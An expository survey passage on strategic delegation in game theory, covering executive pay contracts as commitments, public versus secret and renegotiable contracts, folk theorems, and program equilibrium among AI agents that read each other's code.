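Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret, because contracts are often secret and researchers have to judge how firms compete. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin estimated how pay depends on profits and sales, but the results did not confirm the theory's predictions. Potters and Yang cite more favourable evidence from a 2006 study by Kedia, which found that executives' pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries with strategic substitutes than in those with strategic complements. But this difference between industries could have many causes.

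*Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018) used a change in the law to come closer to testing whether firms use pay to influence their rivals. From 2006, US regulators required listed companies to publish details of how they paid their top executives. If firms do use pay this way, the rule should have made revenue bonuses more useful, but mainly for large firms in industries with strategic substitutes.

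In those industries, about 10% of firms introduced revenue-based pay for their chief executive in the first year that the rule applied to them. The figure was over 15% among firms with above-median market shares and under 7% among the rest. Firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply in 2006 and the others in 2007, and in each group adoption began to rise in the year that the group had to comply. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries with strategic complements.

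Rivals seem to have responded too. Once the rule was in force, a firm's production costs, which Bloomfield used as a proxy for output, were 2.6% lower when its rivals' use of revenue-based pay was one standard deviation higher. There was no such relationship before the rule. The published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), also reports that the change in pay coincided with higher production spending and lower profit margins, as the quantity model predicts.

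Revenue-based pay can have other purposes, such as protecting executives from swings in costs that they can't control. Bloomfield argues that this doesn't explain why firms adopted it after the disclosure rule, which changed what rivals could see but not how hard it was to motivate an executive. Still, only about 15% of firms in these industries used revenue-based pay before the rule and no more than about a quarter did after it, whereas the model predicts that every firm with influence over its rivals would use it.

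## What can publicly known contracts achieve?

Two owners who both offer sales bonuses earn 648 each, although each would earn 900 if neither did. But delegation can also leave both sides better off. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) state in *Observable Contracts* that any Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the players act through delegates whose contracts are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the contracts, knows that the others know them, and so on. Two self-interested principals in a Prisoner's Dilemma could then reach mutual cooperation in a single round.

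### Subgame perfection and empty threats

Polo and Tedeschi formally set out the stages of a delegation game with publicly known contracts in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*. Each principal offers an agent a contract that fixes the agent's pay for every outcome. Once the agents have accepted, the contracts become public. The agents then choose their actions, everyone observes the outcome, and the principals pay what they owe.

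In a game with stages, a Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give a bargaining example. Player 1 makes a low or a high offer. If player 2 accepts the low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. If player 2 accepts the high offer, these amounts are reversed. If player 2 refuses either offer, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, player 2 threatens to refuse the low offer, so player 1 makes the high one. But if player 1 made the low offer, player 2 would do better to accept it and get $1.

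A subgame is the part of a game that remains after moves everyone has seen. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This rules out the empty threat, so player 1 makes the low offer and player 2 accepts it.

A public contract can make the threat credible. Suppose player 2 hires an agent who earns a fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Player 1 knows this, so they make the high offer. Player 2 gains as long as the agent costs less than $4 in total.

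### Paying agents to reach a target

Fershtman and colleagues use a target contract. As Merzoni describes it, the agent's pay depends on the principal's payoff and becomes flat at the level that the principal would get if the principals maximised their joint payoff. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the principals get:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
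| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that each agent's pay equals its principal's payoff up to a target of 3, with nothing extra above that. (As before, the principals' payoffs leave out the agents' pay.) The agents then play a different game:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 whatever it does, so it has no reason to defect. The same is true of agent 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

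Neither principal can gain by changing contracts. If principal 1 appoints an agent with principal 1's own payoffs, that agent always defects. Agent 2 knows the new contract, expects the defection and defects too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Principal 1 ends up with 1 instead of 3. An agent that defected only occasionally would do no better, because agent 2 prefers to defect if there is any chance that agent 1 will.

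If both agents earn their maximum pay, both principals get at least their target payoffs. Because the target payoffs are Pareto optimal, no outcome can give one principal more than its target without giving the other less, so both principals must get exactly their targets.

### What uniqueness requires

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, public contracts make mutual cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because the agents also have an equilibrium in which both defect and earn 1. Both equilibria belong to the same subgame, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out either one. To rule out mutual defection, one has to assume that when one equilibrium is better for both agents, they play that one.

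The agents must also cooperate when they are indifferent. An agent on a target contract never earns less by defecting than by cooperating, and it earns 1 more if the other agent defects, so it could reasonably defect as a precaution. Merzoni objects that the theorem would fail under moral hazard, where a principal has to motivate an agent whose actions it can't observe, because a target contract pays the same for a wide range of actions. If cooperating took even a little more effort than defecting, the agent would defect.

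The principals' choice of contracts raises the same difficulty. If both appoint agents whose payoffs match their own, both agents defect, and neither principal can get more than 1 by changing only their own agent. Mutual defection is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose each principal can choose only between such an agent and a target contract, and that two agents on target contracts cooperate. The target contract then never gives a principal less, and it gives more if the other principal also chooses it. Principals who reject any option that never does better than another and sometimes does worse will choose the target contract. But agents who applied this rule to their own choices would defect, so cooperation is the unique outcome only if the principals follow the rule and the agents don't.

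Some Pareto-optimal outcomes also cannot be equilibria if principals may choose any contract. The outcome in which principal 1 gets 0 and principal 2 gets 5 is Pareto optimal, because any change would leave principal 2 with less. But principal 1 can always get at least 1 by appointing an agent that always defects. Polo and Tedeschi therefore consider only individually rational outcomes, which give each principal at least what they could guarantee themselves against the most hostile opponent, and at least what they could get by staying out of the game.

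Some games also need a harsher contract. In a version of Chicken, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. An agent with a target of 3 would still swerve against one that never does, since 1 is better than 0, so a principal could gain by appointing an agent that never swerves. To prevent this, the other principal needs a contract that pays its agent to crash into a driver who refuses to swerve, even though a crash is that principal's worst outcome. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues describe the 1991 theorem as a partial result for a special class of games.

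### Agents who prefer not to exploit

A principal can avoid the problem of indifference by paying the agent less for exceeding the target than for meeting it. Suppose each agent values mutual cooperation at 2, being exploited at 0, and the other two outcomes at 1:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

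Each agent now strictly prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. If both cooperate, each principal gets 3. A principal who switches to a selfish agent still gets only 1, because the other agent responds by defecting.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If an agent expects the other to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is always worth 1, so it cooperates if p is above one half. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation, so that is the natural equilibrium to expect. Merzoni argues similarly that in a duopoly with many possible contracts, the only symmetric outcome that is Pareto efficient for the firms is a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone.

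Communication can help too. An agent that intends to defect gets 1 whatever the other agent does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to cooperate. Under the target contract, it would gain 2 by deceiving the other agent, so its promises are harder to believe.

But agents willing to cooperate despite some doubt can be exploited. If principal 1 could bind its agent to cooperate exactly 60% of the time, agent 2 would still cooperate, since this is worth 1.2 to it on average. Principal 1 would get 3.8 and principal 2 only 1.8. The target contract prevents this because an agent under it defects at the slightest doubt, but that also makes cooperation more fragile.

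Another solution is to let one side's behaviour depend on whom the other side has appointed. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce where each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers get their clients 3 each. If one client switches to a tough lawyer, both lawyers are aggressive and that client gets 1. The lawyers' types determine what they do, so they have no equilibrium to select. Two tough lawyers are still an equilibrium, but a client never does worse with a flexible lawyer than with a tough one.

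Conditions of this kind can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each side's response depend on the other's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Computer programs that read one another's code are another example of such commitments. With a rich enough set of them, every individually rational payoff of a two-person game can arise in equilibrium, even though each player can choose not to commit. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, proves a related result for contracts that refer to one another, which holds even when principals can't observe their agents' actions.

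### Why misaligned agents can earn more

The agents with values of 2, 0, 1 and 1 are far from sharing their principals' preferences. List the outcomes in the order mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting, and mutual defection. Principal 1's payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, with a mean of 2.25, and agent 1's are 2, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1. Subtracting the means gives

principal: (0.75, −2.25, 2.75, −1.25)

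agent: (1, −1, 0, 0).

The Euclidean lengths of these lists are about 3.84 and 1.41. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives 3, so the correlation is 3/(3.84 × 1.41), or about 0.55. Individual alignment is therefore

IA = 1 − √((1 − 0.55)/2) ≈ 0.53.

The table compares four kinds of agent, assuming that both principals appoint the same kind and that agents who could cooperate in equilibrium do so. The always-defecting agent values exploiting at 3, mutual defection at 2 and the other outcomes at 0.

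| Kind of agent | Individual alignment | Collective alignment of the agents | Each principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's own payoffs, no cooperative ability | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Target contract | 0.81 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Always defects | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Prefers not to exploit | 0.53 | 0.50 | 3 |

Perfectly aligned agents without cooperative ability earn their principals 1 each, while agents with an alignment of only 0.53 earn them 3. But misalignment alone doesn't help. The always-defecting agents earn their principals only 1, although they are slightly better aligned than the agents that prefer not to exploit. The always-defecting agents also have the same collective alignment as the agents on target contracts, who earn 3. The alignment scores measure how far preferences differ, but the outcome depends on whether that difference changes an agent's best replies in a way that benefits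 the principals.

Theorem 1, which bounds the principals' loss for given agents, is consistent with these results. For two aligned agents that can't cooperate, it limits the average loss to 2, which is what the principals lose. For the agents that prefer not to exploit, the bound's misalignment term alone is about 6.3. The principals can't lose more than 2 in this game, so the bound gives them no guarantee. But a large bound doesn't imply a loss, because it has to cover the worst case at a given level of alignment, while a principal choosing an agent looks for one particular set of preferences.

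A principal who used the bound to choose between these two pairs would pick the aligned agents and might get 1 instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues don't propose using the bound this way, since they leave aside how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. The bound is more useful to someone who knows the alignment scores but can't predict how the agents will react to one another.

Aligned agents would also earn 3 each if they could cooperate, so the chosen preferences substitute for some of that ability. They replace only part of it because the appointed agents still need to coordinate, though neither has to act against its own preferences. Collective capability is measured from the worst equilibrium, which here is mutual defection, so agents that reach mutual cooperation have a collective capability of 1. Each is also playing a best reply, so its individual capability is 1 too.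 In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, no way of playing gives a score of 1 on both measures.

### Why sales bonuses led to a contest

Fershtman and Judd reached a less cooperative result in their duopoly because they allowed only contracts based on a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. Polo and Tedeschi explain the difference by how each manager reacts to the rival. In equilibrium, each owner's contract leads to that owner's preferred outcome among those consistent with the rival manager's best replies.

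A sales bonus makes a manager produce more at every level of rival output, but the manager still cuts production by half a unit for each extra unit the rival makes. Because this reaction is fixed, only one outcome satisfies both owners' conditions, which in the earlier example was 36 units each.

Polo and Tedeschi add a term for the rival's profit, which lets an owner choose the strength and direction of the reaction. In the same market, suppose each manager's pay depends on the firm's profit, minus 70 per unit sold, minus 2.2 times the rival's profit. Manager 1 then maximises

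(90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ − 70q₁ − 2.2(90 − q₁ − q₂)q₂,

and the best reply is q₁ = 10 + 0.6q₂. The manager now produces more when the rival does, because a higher output lowers the price on everything the rival sells, and the contract rewards hurting the rival. The heavy charge per unit keeps output low otherwise.

With the same contract at both firms, each makes 25 units, the price is 50, and each owner earns 25 × 40 = 1,000. If owner 1 appoints a manager who makes x units instead, firm 2 makes 10 + 0.6x. Owner 1's profit is then (80 − 1.6x)x, which is highest when x is 25. Owner 1 would earn only about 947 by switching to a manager who maximises only profit. Contracts hostile to the rival thus support a result that is better for both owners than no special contracts.

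### The same contracts can support bad outcomes

Letting contracts include the rival's profit makes cooperation possible, but it also makes the result hard to predict. Suppose both owners instead offer a bonus of 50 per unit plus half of the rival's profit. The best reply becomes q₁ = 70 − 0.75q₂, and each firm makes 40 units. Each owner earns only 400, but neither can gain by changing only their own contract. Including the rival's profit can therefore leave the owners better or worse off than simple sales bonuses would.

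Polo and Tedeschi prove that this holds generally. In their model, contracts can support every individually rational outcome, including inefficient ones, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also drop the 1991 theorem's assumption that an agent's utility from pay is separable from its utility from the actions taken. Results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria are called folk theorems, and they are more familiar from games that the same players repeat many times.

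A folk theorem shows that contracts can support cooperation, but not that principals will find those contracts. Each principal has to choose a contract that fits the other's, and in this model they choose at the same time. If they expect different outcomes, their contracts may produce neither. A focal point helps when the principals are in identical positions, but it is less obvious what that point would be when their costs or bargaining power differ.

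### Cooperation at other people's expense

An outcome that is Pareto optimal for the principals can be bad for everyone else. When the two firms make 25 units each, consumer surplus is 1,250, compared with 1,800 when the managers simply maximise profit, so buyers lose 550 while the owners gain 200 between them. In the outcome where the owners earn only 400 each, consumer surplus is 3,200.

Ordinary commercial promises can work the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that if every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become the best strategy for all of them. A seller that cuts its price wins no customers from competitors that immediately match it.

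Merzoni warns that such collusion may be hard to detect. In a model where firms can renegotiate their managers' contracts and rivals see the final version, the contract that supports collusion looks normal because managers' pay rises with profit. But it gives production costs more weight than they have in profit, which makes managers more cautious about output. Merzoni therefore suggests that competition authorities should examine delegation.

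### What everyone has to know

Like the sales bonuses, these contracts work only if the other side knows which ones are really in force. If principal 1 could secretly use a selfish agent in place of one that prefers not to exploit the other side, agent 2 would keep cooperating and principal 1 would get 5 instead of 3.

The parties must also be able to verify the outcomes that pay depends on. Polo and Tedeschi study contracts that base pay on what both agents do. They concede that such contracts are rare, but argue that more realistic ones, based on figures such as revenue and rivals' profits, can have the same effect.

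Merzoni suggests ways to make contracts visible, such as requiring a firm's governing bodies to approve them or depositing them in public records. Koçkesen and Ok are more doubtful about how far the theory applies, because outsiders can't see the contracts in most real transactions.

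## Does delegation still commit when contracts are secret or can be rewritten?

In the quantity duopoly, public sales bonuses of 18 led each firm to make 36 units and each owner to earn 648. Now suppose the bonuses are secret and manager 2 still makes 36 units. If owner 1 drops manager 1's bonus, manager 2 can't see the change and so can't react to it. Manager 1 then makes (90 − 36)/2 = 27 units, and owner 1 earns 27 × 27 = 729 instead of 648.

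An owner with a secret contract has to take the rival's output as given. Owner 1's best output is then (90 − q₂)/2, which is what a manager with no bonus would choose. The same is true of owner 2, and both conditions hold only when each output is 30. Neither owner offers a bonus, and each earns 900.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes whether the principals play it themselves or act through agents with secret contracts. In a simultaneous game with only one equilibrium, secret delegation therefore does not change the equilibrium outcome. No principal can do better than to appoint a perfectly aligned agent that plays a best reply.

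Secrecy helps the owners in this duopoly because public bonuses had put them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it hurts principals who benefit from public contracts. In the price duopoly, for example, secrecy lowers each owner's profit from 1,008 back to 968. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with target contracts, it replaces mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so each principal gets 1 instead of 3.

The result depends on two conditions that Katz expects to fail in most real cases. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the agent and sharing risk, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. If these conditions fail, terms that exist only to deal with effort or risk can also commit the agent. For example, if selling takes effort and no workable contract fully makes up for it, rivals know without seeing the contract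 that the manager will be reluctant to sell. In the price duopoly, that reluctance would keep prices up, as the charge per unit does.

### When others see a commitment imperfectly

Many commitments are neither fully public nor fully secret. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied commitments that others observe with occasional errors. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has the payoffs below. The labels here describe a market in which a leader can expand and a follower can retreat.

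| | Follower retreats | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by holding, whatever the follower does, so both hold and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader expands, the follower retreats, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will expand treats a report of holding as an error and retreats anyway. But then the leader can hold and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader always expands. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both firms hold and the follower ignores the report. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

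Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. The example has another equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A report of "hold" is then equally likely to be right (the leader held, 1% × 99%) or wrong (the leader expanded, 99% × 1%). The follower is therefore indifferent and can retreat after such a report about 49% of the time, which is just enough to make the leader indifferent too. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, almost the full value of the commitment.

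Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader expands only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium with high commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that with several leaders and followers, small noise can eliminate some subgame-perfect outcomes, but at least one nearly always survives.

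Laboratory evidence favours van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran a similar game with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of accuracy, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The number of leaders who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth when reports were 99% accurate, and from 7 to 14 when they were 90% accurate.

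These followers gave way more readily than the managers in the Berlin experiment on sales bonuses, who refused to cut output enough. One possible reason is that refusing could not make the payoffs more equal, because a leader who expanded got twice as much as the follower whether or not the follower gave way.

Even when others can observe a commitment perfectly, they may not bother to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action has the same effect on equilibrium payoffs as making the action unobservable. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, which leaves the leader free to do something else. Commitment becomes valuable again in models where players are not fully rational.

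### Secret contracts that support a threat

A secret bonus fails in the duopoly because the manager makes the extra units, which cost the owner money. A successful threat avoids that cost because the agent never has to carry it out.

In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, player 1 keeps $5 with a low offer and $1 with a high one. Player 2 could get the high offer by publicly hiring an agent who is paid only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Suppose instead that player 1 can see the agent but not the contract, which could be this tough one or a weak one that pays the same fee for accepting either offer.

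If player 1 thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough, the high offer is best, because the low one is worth at most 0.2 × $5 = $1. The agent then accepts under either contract, and player 2 pays the same fee, so player 2 gains nothing by secretly switching to the weak contract.

But there is also an equilibrium in which player 2 hires no one. If player 1 would assume that any agent had a weak contract, hiring one would only waste the fee. Both are sequential equilibria, meaning that each player's plan is optimal at every point in the game, given beliefs consistent with the strategies. Both also satisfy trembling-hand perfection, a test that allows for small mistakes.

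Koçkesen and Ok find the equilibrium without an agent implausible. Player 2 could accept a low offer without help, so they wouldn't pay an agent to do it. If player 1 unexpectedly meets an agent, player 1 should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. Treating a player's past choice as evidence of what they plan to do next is called forward induction. Koçkesen and Ok formalize this in a stricter equilibrium concept, the well-supported equilibrium. If there are equilibria in which hiring is expected, a player who is surprised to meet an agent must believe and act as they would in one of them.

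Their theorems cover finite two-player games in which the players take turns, see every earlier move and have only one subgame-perfect outcome. Only one principal can delegate. If delegation is cheap enough, that principal can get any payoff, before the cost of the agent, that meets two conditions:

- It is at least the principal's subgame-perfect payoff.
- The principal gets it in some Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the other player acts rationally at every point.

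This result applies to sequential equilibrium. If one of these payoffs is strictly higher than the subgame-perfect payoff, the principal hires an agent in every well-supported equilibrium.

The duopoly illustrates this if firm 1 moves first. Suppose firm 1 can make 30 or 45 units, and firm 2 sees firm 1's output before making 22.5, 30 or 45. If both maximise profit, firm 1 makes 45, firm 2 makes 22.5, and owner 2 earns 506.25. Now suppose owner 2 secretly appoints a manager who answers 45 with 45, which leaves both firms with zero profit, and answers 30 with 30. If firm 1 expects this, it makes 30 units and each owner earns 900. When firm 1 makes 30, an output of 30 also maximises owner 2's own profit, so owner 2 has no reason to secretly appoint anyone else.

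The case for such threats depends on how players interpret an unexpected agent, and Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that the experimental evidence on forward induction is mixed. They also cite an ultimatum experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy whose results fit none of the theories well, although its players could not choose to play for themselves.

Another objection is that a cautious principal might rule out the tough contract because, for player 2, it is never better than the weak one against any given offer and is worse against a low offer. But if there is even a small chance that player 1 will see the contract, the tough one can do better, so this objection doesn't rule out the equilibrium with the agent either.

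*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which secret delegation helps a player who could have played in person. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation. Koçkesen and Ok credit Fershtman and Kalai with the point that Katz's result has limited implications for games with sequential moves.

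In *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007), Koçkesen lets both principals in a sequential game sign secret contracts. Any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game can then be a sequential equilibrium outcome, as long as it gives both principals more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. This can make both better off than in the subgame-perfect outcome.

Suppose a founder can stay out of a joint venture, which leaves the founder and a partner with 1 each, or join it. If the founder joins, the partner can share the proceeds, which gives them 3 each, or seize them. After a seizure, the founder can accept the loss, which leaves the founder with 0.5 and the partner with 4, or sue, which leaves both with 0. The founder would rather keep 0.5 than sue, so the partner would seize the proceeds. The founder therefore stays out and gets 1. If the founder instead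 joins through an agent whom the partner expects to sue after a seizure, the partner shares the proceeds and both get 3.

### When principal and agent can rewrite the contract

A public contract also loses its effect if the parties can secretly change it. Suppose owner 1 announces a bonus of 18, and manager 2 responds by cutting output to 24. If owner 1 then secretly cancelled the bonus, manager 1 would make (90 − 24)/2 = 33 units, and owner 1 would earn 1,089 instead of 1,008. The extra profit is enough to compensate manager 1 for the change. Manager 2 can foresee this and so has no reason to cut output.

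Renegotiation also undermines threats, even when contracts are public. If player 1 makes a low offer to an agent with a tough contract, refusing it would give up the $1 offered to player 2. Player 2 and the agent can share that dollar by agreeing to new terms under which the agent accepts. Player 1 expects this and makes the low offer. So contracts have no commitment value in these sequential games, whether public or secret, if the principal and agent have the same information and can renegotiate freely.

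The threat can survive if renegotiation is expensive. In the bargaining game, new terms would save at most $1, so the parties won't renegotiate if doing so costs $1 or more.

### How an information gap can protect a contract

Renegotiation can also fail because one party knows something that the other doesn't. In *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) give an example in which the agent sees the other side's offer but the principal never does. A seller, for instance, may know that an agent has sold an item but not the price.

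In their version of the bargaining game, accepting a low offer is worth 1 to player 2's side, accepting a high one is worth 2, and refusing either is worth nothing. The agent collects this money and owes player 2 a payment of 2 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. After a high offer, the agent breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by refusing, so it accepts. After a low offer, it loses 1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses.

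Suppose player 1 makes the low offer anyway. The agent could propose to accept it and pay player 2 0.75. Both would be better off than if the agent refused. But an agent that had received a high offer would also like to pay 0.75 instead of 2. Player 2 can't tell the two cases apart, believes the offer was high and rejects the new terms. The threat to refuse a low offer therefore remains credible, and player 1 makes a high offer.

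This protection would disappear if player 2 could verify the offer later, because the parties could then write terms that depend on the offer (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009, *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*).

An information gap doesn't always protect a threat. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, two players each choose left or right, and Player 1 chooses first. Both want their choices to match, but they disagree about which match is better. The payoffs to Players 1 and 2 are 2 and 1 if both choose left, 1 and 2 if both choose right, and 0 each if they differ.

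Player 2 would like an agent that always chooses right, which requires a contract under which the agent owes 2 for choosing right and at least 3 for choosing left. If player 1 chooses left, the agent can offer to pay 2.5 for either choice instead. Player 2 accepts, because 2.5 is better than 2 whichever move player 1 made. The agent then chooses left too and loses 1.5 instead of 2. Player 1 foresees this and chooses left. In the bargaining game, by contrast, the agent could not afford an offer that was better for player 2 in every case.

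The missing information can also be about costs. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will rewrite the contract once the competitor has entered, so it doesn't deter entry. If one of them has private information, a promise to keep output high can survive, because they may be unable to agree on an output cut that gives neither side a reason to misrepresent what it knows. The firm and its workers can therefore benefit from the information gap.

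In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse a similar entry game. A competitor gains 2 by entering if the incumbent accommodates it and loses 1 if the incumbent fights. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting costs the incumbent 10 more than accommodating if its production costs are low and 30 more if they are high. Only the incumbent knows its production costs. Its contract with a lender makes it pay a penalty if it accommodates.

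A penalty above 30 would make the incumbent fight in both cases, but the incumbent and lender would renegotiate it away. After entry, the incumbent could offer the lender 5 more than the lender would get from a fight, in return for dropping the penalty. The lender would accept because it expects that, if it refuses, the incumbent will fight and owe no penalty.

A penalty of 12 does survive renegotiation. A high-cost incumbent pays it and accommodates, while a low-cost one fights. The low-cost incumbent would pay up to 10 to escape the penalty, but a lender that accepted would give up 12 for at most 10 if the incumbent's costs were actually high. The competitor therefore expects a fight only if costs are low, and it stays out if the probability of low costs is above two thirds.

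The contract must let the incumbent back down when fighting would hurt it most. *Commitment without Reputation*, a later paper by Gerratana and Koçkesen, extends the analysis to other two-stage games. It finds that with public contracts, the second mover gets the best payoff available from threats that survive renegotiation. With secret contracts, many outcomes are possible. In the entry game, for example, the competitor may enter and the incumbent accommodate it.

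Private information can also help delegation commit in simultaneous games. Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 paper describes a model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) in which principals announce contracts publicly and can then rewrite them in secret. Each agent later learns something that affects its payoff and may quit before the agents act. Whether the announcement has any commitment value depends on whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes and whether one side's actions help or harm the other.

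### Several agents with separate owners

A principal can also gain commitment by using several agents. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, study firms that delegate decisions to other firms. They find that delegation can be a credible commitment even when contracts are secret or renegotiable, if and only if there are several agent firms with separate owners.

Suppose a manufacturer sells through independent dealers. Each dealer knows that the manufacturer could later give another dealer better terms at the first dealer's expense, so it accepts only contracts that would still be worthwhile if that happened. This limits which contracts the manufacturer can sign, and a rival can account for the limit without seeing the contracts. If one company owned all the dealers, it would care only about their combined profit and could renegotiate all the contracts together.

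Delegation can make the manufacturer's side either more or less aggressive, depending on how the dealers compete. It can therefore be useful whether the rivals' actions are strategic substitutes or complements.

### Commitment value under each set of conditions

In the table, "fixed" means that principal and agent can't change the contract, and "renegotiable" means that they can do so freely.

| Order of moves | Contract | Can the parties change it? | Commitment value |
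|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Public | Fixed | High, but both principals may end up worse off |
| Simultaneous | Secret | Fixed | None in the standard case; some if the contract must also deal with effort or risk, or if there are several separately owned agents |
| Simultaneous | Public at first | Renegotiable in secret | None in the standard case; some if agents have private information or there are several with separate owners |
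| Simultaneous | Secret | Renegotiable | None in the standard case; some with several separately owned agents |
| Sequential | Public | Fixed | High, because the agent's threats are credible |
| Sequential | Secret | Fixed | Possible, but it depends on what the other side believes about the contract |
| Sequential | Public | Renegotiable | None if principal and agent have the same information; sometimes partial if they don't |
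| Sequential | Secret | Renegotiable | None if principal and agent have the same information; otherwise possible in some games, often alongside an equilibrium without it |

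## Do AI agents make delegation a stronger commitment?

An owner and a manager can secretly replace a tough contract with a softer one, and rivals who expect this will ignore the tough contract. A software agent can reduce this doubt because its owner can let the other side read its instructions, and can fix them so that the agent cannot renegotiate. Software is also easy to copy exactly, so two parties can check that they have appointed the same agent. But an owner can just as easily show the other side one program and run another, which keeps the agent's real instructions secret.

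Much of the theory starts from the ideal case, in which everyone can read the programs that the others will actually run.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a strategy. Each program receives the other's code as input and produces a strategy for its owner. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

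In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose a program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they differ. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1. The program avoids circular reasoning because it only compares text and never has to predict what the other program will do.

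Under target contracts, two agents could still end up in an equilibrium where both defect. Two copies of this program can't do this, because their code determines what they do. But the players still have to choose the program. If one submits a program that always defects, the other can't get a payoff above 1, so mutual defection is also a program equilibrium.

The comparison is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, even if they do the same thing. An extra space in one of them would also make them defect.

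One remedy, studied in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs cooperate with each other. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove this, so the statement is provable and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gains nothing, because no proof exists that it will cooperate. The original version needs an unlimited search for proofs, and the 2016 paper uses a limited search instead, which a real computer could carry out.

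Another remedy is a program that runs the other player's program and copies what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other without end, so each cooperates outright with a small probability ε and simulates the other otherwise. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain then cooperates. With ε at 0.05, the chain has 20 links on average. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, no program averages more than 3 against it as long as ε is at most one third.

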